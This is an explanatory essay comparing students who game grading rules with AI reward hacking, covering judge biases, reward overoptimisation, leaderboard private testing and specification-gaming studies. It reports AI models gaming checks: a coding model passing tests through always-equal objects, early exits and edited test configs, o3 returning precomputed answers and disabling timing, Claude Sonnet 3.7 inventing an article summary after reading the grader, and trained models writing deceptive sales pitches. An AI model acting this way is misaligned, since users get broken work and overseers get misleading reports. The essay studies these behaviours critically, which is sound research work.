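A model that can't choose its questions may still be able to skip some. Whether this pays depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs w points and declining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − w(1 − p), so it beats declining only when

p > w / (1 + w).

A model never scores lower by guessing than by declining if wrong answers carry no penalty. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the model scores higher on average by declining any question it has less than an even chance of getting right.

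Giving −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for declining could stop a model trained with GRPO from learning to solve hard questions. Suppose the model responds to a hard question four times, answering wrongly three times and declining once. The average reward is −0.75, and subtracting it gives declining an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.25. If training continues until the model always declines, all the rewards and advantages are 0, and the model no longer makes attempts from which it could learn a better method.

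A test that reports accuracy only on answered questions gives a model a stronger incentive to skip hard ones. A model that gets 95% of 60 easy questions and 30% of 40 hard ones right would score 69% if it answered everything, but 95% if it declined all the hard questions. Withdrawing from a hard course protected a Georgia student's average in the same way.

These calculations describe incentives and don't show that trained models behave this way. Declining to answer is often right, since many users would rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong answer. It becomes gaming only when the model skips questions it could have answered, or could have learned to answer, and the user wanted it to try. The closest experimental result is probably from Cheng and colleagues, whose model ended up writing "Thank you." instead of solutions, but it was exploiting a flaw in its reward model, not avoiding hard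 questions in particular.

A model could also respond to a vague task by choosing the interpretation that is easiest to satisfy. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking by coding agents, includes 154 difficult programming problems, nine of which turned out to be ambiguous. In some, several outputs were valid but the checker accepted only one, and in others the tests contradicted the instructions. Agents cheated much more often on these nine problems. But on some of them an honest solution had almost no chance of passing, so the agents may have been responding to an impossible test. The result doesn't show that they would choose the easiest reading of a vague request when a more demanding reading could also succeed.

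### When models pick their own goals

A direct test would let a model pick from tasks of different difficulty. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, an ordered list of two or four ingredients. The game then showed whether the guess was right. It ended with a surprise test on all the recipes. The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. The table gives averages for the people and four of the models.

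| Player | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Repeated the previous choice | Correct while choosing freely | Correct in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 61% | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 93% | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 was usually right when it chose its own potion, but it then failed most of a test that covered all the potions. Its results resemble those of a student who takes the same easy course every term. Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's pattern of results as indicative of reward hacking.

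The experiment doesn't isolate a preference for easy tasks, though. GPT-5 almost always repeated its previous choice. A player who sticks with the first recipe that works will usually end up with a short one, because a two-ingredient recipe has only 12 possible orders and a four-ingredient recipe has 24. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive and hardly ever succeeded. The potion it chose most often was the first on the list in every run, so position seems to have affected its choices more than difficulty did. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose short recipes about as often as people did and learned nearly everything.

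The players also had no score to protect, since nobody paid the people extra for learning recipes and the researchers didn't train the models on the outcome of their choices. To find out whether rewards teach a model to seek easy work, an experimenter would need to train one version on a reward that counts every success equally and another on a reward that adjusts for difficulty, then offer both the same choice of unfamiliar tasks. The experimenter would also have to vary the order of the list and give no reward for repeating a solved task.

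## Training and testing AI against rankings and judges

Work such as a short story or a sales pitch can't be checked against an answer key the way a mathematics problem can, so developers usually have a person or another model choose the better of two attempts, then convert many such choices into scores. Public leaderboards use the same method to rank AI systems. The scores depend on the judge's tastes as well as on quality, much as a student's grades depend on who teaches the courses.

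### Turning choices into scores

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score R, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

where e is about 2.718. Suppose judges prefer A to B 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. A's score must then be 1.1 higher than B's, because e^1.1 is about 3. If judges also prefer B to C 75% of the time, A's score is 2.2 higher than C's. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared them. Leaderboards usually rescale the scores to look like chess ratings, known as Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

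When developers train a language model against a reward model fitted to such choices, they usually penalise the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, as Singhal, Xu and colleagues explain in *A Long Way to Go* (2023).

### Biased judges and lenient courses

A biased judge is like a lenient course because it gives some answers higher scores than others of equal quality. A judge that raises every score by the same amount does no harm, because the differences between scores stay the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which ranks every output correctly.

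Comparisons become biased when a judge favors a feature that one answer has and another lacks. If a judge adds 0.5 to the score of the longer of two equally good answers, the longer one wins 62% of the time. Scoring attempts against others at the same task removes the benefit of easy tasks, but not this bias, because attempts at the same task can differ in length. A model that can't choose its tasks can still learn to write in whatever style the judge favors.

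### Longer answers

Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the improvement from preference training came from longer responses. They trained Llama-7B, an early open model, on three sets of preferences. The table shows length in tokens and win rates against the model before this training.

| Source of preferences | Length before | Length after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
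|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes on a technical forum | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Artificial preferences | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The middle column comes from comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. On the human choices, answers of a given length scored hardly any better than before, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers. The forum answers were already close to the length limit, which probably explains part of the difference.

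For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward at a target length and ignored what the answer said. It did about as well as the learned reward. The win rates came from language models acting as judges, and the researchers warn that these judges may favour length too. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because on the first dataset the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on length. Training for length seems to have improved something else, perhaps how much detail the answers gave.

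They also balanced the human choices so that long answers won no more often than short ones. The reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Apparently, much of what it had learned was that people preferred longer answers.

Newer models have the same problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that preference training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on one test, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a changed reward, the answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the test score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the extra text wasn't necessary. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions. When the reward didn't discourage length, answers grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times the length of the reference answers, and the judge's scores rose too.

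*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training works even with a good deal of error in its rewards. But in one set of its experiments, answers grew almost to the 5,000-token limit, and by the end of training the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of them. The paper leaves open whether the extra text was useful. With one other judge, the average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

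### Bold text and bullet points

Judges reward other features besides length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines five such biases in reward models, including preferences for more paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists others, such as agreement with the user and redundant whitespace, and argues that correcting one bias shifts training towards the others. Similarly, a student who can no longer take film appreciation might look for the next easiest course.

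Language models used as judges often strongly prefer formatted answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five preferred the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people who judged the same pairs preferred it 57% of the time on average. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that the models' preference goes well beyond any real gain in readability. Earlier researchers had worried more that judges would favour an answer because of its position, but the same tests found almost no such bias.

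### When more training makes answers worse

If a judge's errors are small, training against it may still improve quality for a while. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measured when the improvement stops. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

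They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the choice of outputs has moved from the original model's. The gold score, starting from zero, then followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

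reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation offsets that rise. Both depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d = 2 and returns to zero when d = 4. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 150 answers per question, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, because each step starts where the previous one ended.

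Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

Ordinary random error, the source of regressional Goodhart, can't explain the fall, because with only that kind of error, a higher proxy score would still mean higher quality on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that the noise must have had a less simple distribution or that another kind of Goodhart effect contributed. They also measured agreement with a larger model, which may have its own biases.

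Later experiments found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. In its medical experiment, the true score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

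*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. After training, the model's answers had more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions, and from wrong to right on four. The paper's full title calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so some of the lost accuracy may come from the model avoiding an answer rather than giving a wrong one.

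The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls this pattern "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work showing that, with an imperfect proxy, quality can also improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. The outcome depends on whether optimisation favours answers that the proxy gets wrong.

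### More comparisons and more accurate judges

The 2022 study didn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

If K is large, going from 1,000 to 1 million comparisons would raise the gain by only about 41%. Increasing K well beyond log M adds nothing and risks over-optimisation.

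They prove a version of this for a simplified case in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. To test it, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the experiments support very slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. They tested best-of-n sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but left training an actual policy for later work.

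Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that using a more accurate judge often made training worse. They used language models to judge short stories. Some judges reasoned before choosing, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a large reference model that the researchers had trained on Reddit votes, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the judges that answered at once produced a better story-writing model, as scored by the same reference model.

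Further training could also make a single judge more accurate but less useful for training a writer. One reasoning judge agreed with the reference 79.2% of the time partway through its training and 82.3% later, but the earlier version was better for training a writer. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that this is because accuracy on a fixed set of human stories is a poor predictor of accuracy on the unusual stories a model writes once it is trained to score well with the judge.

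High scores also went with repetitive writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated model had the same opening line. The reference model answers without reasoning, so it may favour writers whose judges did the same. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the writers trained by the quick judges in 42, close to an even split. The study gives good reason to doubt that a judge's accuracy predicts how well it trains writers, but much weaker evidence that judges shouldn't reason.

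### Competing for an audience

Unlike the judges discussed so far, customers and voters have a stake in the answers, and a developer could train a model directly on their choices. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

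For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them in the role of 20 different people. The researchers trained the model to imitate the message that most of these simulated people preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. GPT-4o then checked messages on new topics, looking for misrepresentation in those about products and disinformation in those about candidates and articles.

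The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against its original version.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
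| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The 188.6% rise that the abstract reports for social media is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, and some of the other increases amount to a few messages in a thousand. The abstract also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

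The link between winning and deceiving is weaker than the abstract suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly won more often, and Llama's social media posts won more often and became more accurate. Still, the audience saw only the two messages, so it presumably had no way to catch an invented detail. A student with an A from a lenient course has a similar advantage when the reader of the transcript doesn't know how the course was graded.

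The sales gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). When El and Zou matched the two trained versions against each other, the version trained with text feedback led by an average of 0.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 3 to 5 points against the untrained model. Because each gain comes at a competitor's expense, most of the advantage disappears once everyone trains this way, as it does for the students who both take an extra AP course, but the deceptive messages remain.

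### Private entries on a public leaderboard

The best-known public ranking of AI systems is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. A Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

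*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on the leaderboard and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

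To test the role of luck, *The Leaderboard Illusion* entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. This is true, but a developer with many entries can exploit that random error.

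Suppose a developer enters several copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. Each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is close to what the margins in the Cohere experiment imply. The expected score of the best copy depends on the number of entries:

| Private entries | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |
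| 50 | 1,222 |

The developer gains 20 points from 27 entries without improving anything. Users would barely notice the difference, since a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of votes. But the gain may move the model up several places in the ranking, since four models scored between Cohere's identical copies, which were 17 points apart.

The gain depends on how noisy the scores are. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the 100-point figure depends on an arbitrarily chosen spread, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In the table above, an 11-point gain would correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 points instead of 10.

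LMArena also notes that the effect fades as new votes arrive. If the winning copy receives as many new votes as it had during testing, its expected advantage falls from 20 points to 10. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena said it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This seems a reasonable answer to the problem of luck, although the position that gets reported may be a high one from the first days after release.

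Versions of a model usually differ, so choosing the highest scorer can also mean choosing a better model, which LMArena regards as a benefit of private testing. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may well be real. But "better" here means better at winning votes, and *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that length is a dominant stylistic influence on votes in large public comparisons.

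Developers can also learn from the votes and prompts that their entries collect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard.

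The two sides also disagree about whether private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer can enter as many versions as the site has room for. If LMArena is right, private testing is at most a form of gaming that the rules allow.

Developers competing in a ranking resemble students choosing courses more closely than anything in training does. They know how the ranking works, want a high place in it and decide which of their results will count. But a developer can see the votes before making that decision, while a student has to enrol in a lenient course before seeing the grade. Georgia students who withdrew from courses that were going badly had a weaker version of the developer's advantage.

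## How students and trained models find a loophole

A developer who enters 27 versions of a model on a leaderboard has worked out what the rules reward. The senior at Sarasota High School who quietly added courses after finding out how the school broke ties had done the same. A model in training can come to exploit a scoring rule without anyone, including the model, having worked out what the rule rewards. How much this makes the model different from a student depends on what it learns about its own scoring during training, which researchers have recently begun to measure.

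### Forecasting a grade and reinforcing an answer

A student choosing between two courses has to guess what grade they would get in each. The student with a 3.80 average over 30 credits might expect about 3.3 in chemistry and 3.9 in film appreciation, each worth three credits. With those grades, chemistry would lower their GPA by 0.045 points and film appreciation would raise it by 0.009, so they have to decide whether their interest in chemistry is worth a GPA 0.054 points lower. They can decide before attending a class if they know the formula, the likely grades and their own preferences.

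A model trained with reinforcement learning can find a loophole by chance. Suppose each attempt by a coding model has a 1% chance of producing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. About 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one such trick. If the problem is too hard for the model and the other seven attempts fail, the average reward is 0.125. The trick gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, so training makes the trick more likely. In a first pass through 3,000 problems, the trick would turn up in about 230 groups, and more often after that.

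On a problem that the model usually solves honestly, the honest answers also score 1, so the trick gains little or nothing. Training also can't reinforce a trick that the model never happens to try, whereas a student who has never taken film appreciation can find out from a friend that it's easy.

Real students are less calculating than this. Students at Williams College who got a low grade in a department were less likely to take another course there, which looks a lot like reinforcement. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about tests, grading and cheating before reinforcement learning begins, so they could in principle do some of what a calculating student does.

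### Whether a trained model wants reward

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner makes the best-known argument that being shaped by reward differs from wanting it. In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", he describes reward as something the training algorithm uses to change a model, which need not perceive the reward, let alone value it.

Turner gives the example of an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the AI's network was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the AI later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has strengthened its habits for dealing with rubbish and given it none for pressing buttons. Turner concludes that reinforcement learning won't, by default, produce a system whose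 main goal is reward.

The conclusion depends on what the model thinks about during training. If it sometimes thinks about how its work will be scored, and acting on that thought earns more reward, training strengthens both the thought and the action. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the opposing case in the same year. Human evaluators make mistakes, and when they do, a model that predicts what they will reward scores higher than one that does what they intended. Cotra argued that, over enough varied tasks, training would favour the model that predicts the evaluators.

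Selecting among learners can also produce reward-seeking behaviour, as it did when Krueger and colleagues repeatedly replaced their worst learners with copies of the best. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the highest scorer applies a similar selection pressure.

Both sides can explain the bicycle that rode in circles, so examples of reward hacking don't show which is right. Their predictions differ more clearly when the scoring changes. A model with only habits should keep using its old trick until training gradually removes it, while one that aims at a high score should look for whatever now scores well as soon as it learns of the change.

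### A coding model's knowledge of its tests

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) looks closely at what a model learns about its scoring. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model with 14 billion parameters, on about 3,200 programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed, and the researchers had left three holes in the testing program. A solution could return an object that counts as equal to any answer, make the program exit before the tests ran properly, or alter the tests' configuration file. The model saw only the problem statements, which didn't mention the holes. The researchers used a second, complete set of tests that didn't affect the reward to check whether solutions really worked.

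The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around training step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of solutions were hacks, meaning they scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and under 10% on the complete ones.

At many points during training, the researchers also showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether some mechanism could let it pass anyway. Two other language models scored the replies. The model's ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the test results at step 47, and its ability to explain an exploit at step 103. Hacking became frequent only at about step 164.

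These replies helped to predict later hacking. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that did well on the questions were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, while those that did badly were still hacking only 5% of the time.

"Frequent" here means that at least a quarter of solutions were hacks at two checks in a row, and individual hacks came much earlier. The pattern looks like a student who first learns how grading works and then starts choosing courses by it only if those earlier hacks are left out. In one example, the model had already used the object that equals everything at step 40, and in its reasoning it treated this as a legitimate solution. At step 80 it was unsure whether the trick counted. At step 140 it acknowledged that the code didn't solve the problem and submitted it because it would pass the tests.

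The same shift appeared across the fixed set of hacked solutions. At step 40, the model's reasoning justified 82% of them as correct and described 11% as wrong. By step 200, it justified 14% and described 74% as wrong. So the model exploited the loophole at least some of the time before it understood it, as Turner's account would suggest, and its understanding grew while training rewarded the exploit. A student who pads a transcript normally understands the loophole before using it.

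The questions mention a limited evaluator and ask whether there is a way past it, so they may overstate what the model was thinking as it worked. A model could spot a flaw when prompted but not use it. Beigi and colleagues have some evidence that this model did use its knowledge of the flaw. They found patterns in its internal activity that went with good replies, and when they removed those patterns, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points. Coding accuracy in a setting without the tests fell only from 61% to 59%. Removing the patterns also produced more ordinary failures and fewer partly correct solutions, so it affected more than hacking.

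### Closing two holes out of three

The researchers then changed the scoring, which might show whether the model was hacking out of habit or in pursuit of an aim. They copied the model at about step 180, when roughly 40% of its solutions were hacks, and kept training the copies under different rules, without telling them the rules had changed.

In three of the copies, the researchers closed two of the loopholes and left one open. Sixty steps later, 85–91% of each copy's hacks used the remaining loophole. Each copy's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did.

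Beigi and colleagues describe this as adapting to whatever the tests still reward. They may be right, but plain reinforcement would produce the same result. If a model uses three tricks and two stop earning reward, it will come to rely on the third, just as students would fill their timetables with water courses if every other easy option closed. The earlier rise in explanations is harder to account for this way, though it could also mean that describing a trick takes less training than carrying it out. A sharper test would be to describe a new loophole to the model and see whether it used it at once.

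Another copy received rewards from the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while its replies to the questions hardly changed. When the flawed tests came back after 80 steps, hacking became frequent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. In this respect the model does resemble a student, who still remembers which courses are easy after the school stops ranking students.

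Knowing about an exploit does not always lead to using it, either. Among the smaller models the researchers trained, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 tuned to follow instructions did best on the questions, but it hacked less than the comparable versions of two other models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that it hacked less because of its safety training.

### Gaming a task after training ends

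A trained language model can read the rule, which the bicycle and the boat could not do. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described several cases in which OpenAI's model o3 did this. On one task, o3 had to make a program run faster. It searched the running software for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that made the timing accurate. METR found such behaviour far more often on tasks where the model could see the scoring code.

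METR also asked o3 afterwards whether its approach had been what the user intended, and it answered that it had not. If o3 could have given the same answer beforehand, simple misunderstanding can't fully explain what it did. But the answer doesn't show that o3 weighed the user's wishes against the score and chose the score, because a model, like a student, can judge finished work by a standard it wasn't applying while it worked.

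METR's examples came mostly from coding and from one model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested a wider range of models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In the sales setting, a model had to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but the genuine sales fell short of its quota. It could meet the quota by logging a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount. In the customer-service setting, the model was supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measured whether it left the link out more often for angry customers than for friendly ones.

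Every leading model tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Developers have released newer models since, so these rates describe an earlier generation.

In a data-entry setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to complete several small tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The model noticed this, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. This is much more like the student than the boat, because the model looked up the rule and then wrote an answer that would pass. Inventing a summary is also worse than taking an easy course like film appreciation, because the student's transcript is still accurate.

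### Reasoning training and time to think

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models to find out whether reinforcement learning contributes to this behaviour. In each pair, the developer had produced the second model by training the first to reason, using rewards for tasks such as mathematics and coding. The second model gamed its tasks more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. A 170% increase would take a model from gaming 10% of its tasks to gaming 27%.

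The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Coding problems probably made up much of the training, so the models may have learned coding tricks then and reused them. The smaller rise in the other settings is more interesting because the models were probably not trained on tasks involving angry customers.

Some of the increase came from ability. The researchers note that models without the reasoning training sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them. The two models in a comparison may also differ in more than reasoning training. The second OLMo model, for instance, had also gone through preference training. The comparison gives good evidence that reasoning training and the changes that accompany it raise the rate of gaming, but it can't show whether the models learned particular exploits, a general habit of chasing scores, or just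 how to complete tasks.

More reasoning should lead to more gaming if models game tasks by deliberating, but it might give them a chance to reconsider if they do it by habit. All six models for which the researchers could adjust the amount of reasoning gamed more at the high level than at the low one, though the differences were small and the margins of error overlapped in three cases. However, the two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all, and every model had at least one test setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. Both explanations seem partly right, in proportions that vary with the model and the task.

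Instructions about the models' options also affected their behavior. When the researchers told models to skip any task that couldn't be done, the rate of invented answers in the data-entry setting fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. Many of the models may have been making things up because they thought they had to submit something. Explicitly forbidding a particular exploit brought its use close to zero in the sales setting but had much less effect in coding, and this approach requires the user to know about the exploit already.

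### Seventy-two simulated institutions

None of these tasks resembles a school's ranking rule very closely. The nearest thing to a direct test on human institutions is SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems described in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether a model rewarded for doing well under a set of rules would find ways to obey the rules while defeating their purpose.

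Thirty-two of the systems come from real regulations, such as US rules on insider trading, in which people had found loopholes that the authorities later closed. The researchers removed the amendments, or "patches", and checked whether a model could find the loopholes again. Another 20 are synthetic systems with loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 retell the synthetic systems in invented worlds. One type of planted loophole involves schools, such as one that is funded according to its graduation rate and discharges students with low scores.

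In one of the real cases, the model plays a traveller buying an airline ticket, who earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. A known loophole is to book a cheaper flight that stops at the traveller's destination on its way somewhere else, and get off there.

Training works as follows:

1. The model, Qwen3-30B, reads the rules, its role and the scoring criteria, and writes six plans.
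2. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, translates each plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their consequences from a hidden description of the system, and calculates a score.
3. A plan that breaks a current rule earns nothing. A valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six.
4. Training strengthens the plans that earned more than the group's average.
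5. The researchers' program turns each successful exploit into a new rule against it and adds that rule to the prompt.

The researchers compared ten rounds of training, in which the model made 60 attempts at each system, with three methods that also had 60 attempts but no training. The simplest method took all 60 plans from the original model at once. In repeated prompting, the model saw the growing list of rules, and in evolutionary search, it combined and altered its best plans. The table shows the percentage of patches for which each method found the matching loophole.

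| Method | Real regulations | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans at once, no training | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, although nobody had told the model to look for loopholes. About 91% of its plans matched at least one patch, compared with 84% of the plans written all at once.

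### How much the training added

An untrained model asked for 60 plans found more than half of the real loopholes, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. In a system with about ten patches, such as the airline one, that is less than one extra loophole.

The untrained model did so well partly because a loophole provides what the prompt asks for. The prompt describes the rules, lists what earns points and sets the model a task. In the newsletter *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) calls the tasks "basically capability evals with some dash of grey morality". Someone who gets a point for every dollar saved on a flight will look for cheap tickets, and the scoring doesn't reward them for considering the airline. The model is like a student who has been given the ranking formula and told to rank as high as possible.

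The model may also have been repeating loopholes from its training data. Liu and colleagues chose loopholes that were already public, from news reports, forums and policy documents, and that data probably covered many of them. In a case about drug patents, the model found loopholes in roughly the order in which US authorities had closed them, in 2003 and 2013, then found others that legislators had only proposed to close. This is what one would expect from a model trained on accounts of that history, including the proposals, though the researchers present it as an example of the model finding something new.

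The fictional systems are the best test of whether a model is relying on memory, because they refer to no real institution. On these systems, the untrained model's 60 plans beat reinforcement learning by 8.5 points. The fictional systems differ from the synthetic ones only in their story, yet the untrained model's result rose from 44% on the synthetic set to 61% on the fictional one. If a change of story can move the result that much, a 7.5-point lead on the real regulations isn't strong evidence that training matters.

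A different result favours training. When the researchers trained the model only on the real regulations and tested it on the other two sets, the best version scored over 15 points higher than models trained directly on those sets, which would put it ahead of every method in the table. This suggests that the model learned something general about rules. However, picking the best of several versions after seeing their results inflates the figure, as it does when a developer picks the best of many leaderboard entries.

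Liu and colleagues also trained four other open models, which found between 46% and 52% of the real loopholes. They take this as a sign that the behaviour isn't limited to one model. But all four did worse than the original model did without training, and we can't tell what training contributed without results for each of the four before training.

### Judges and simulators

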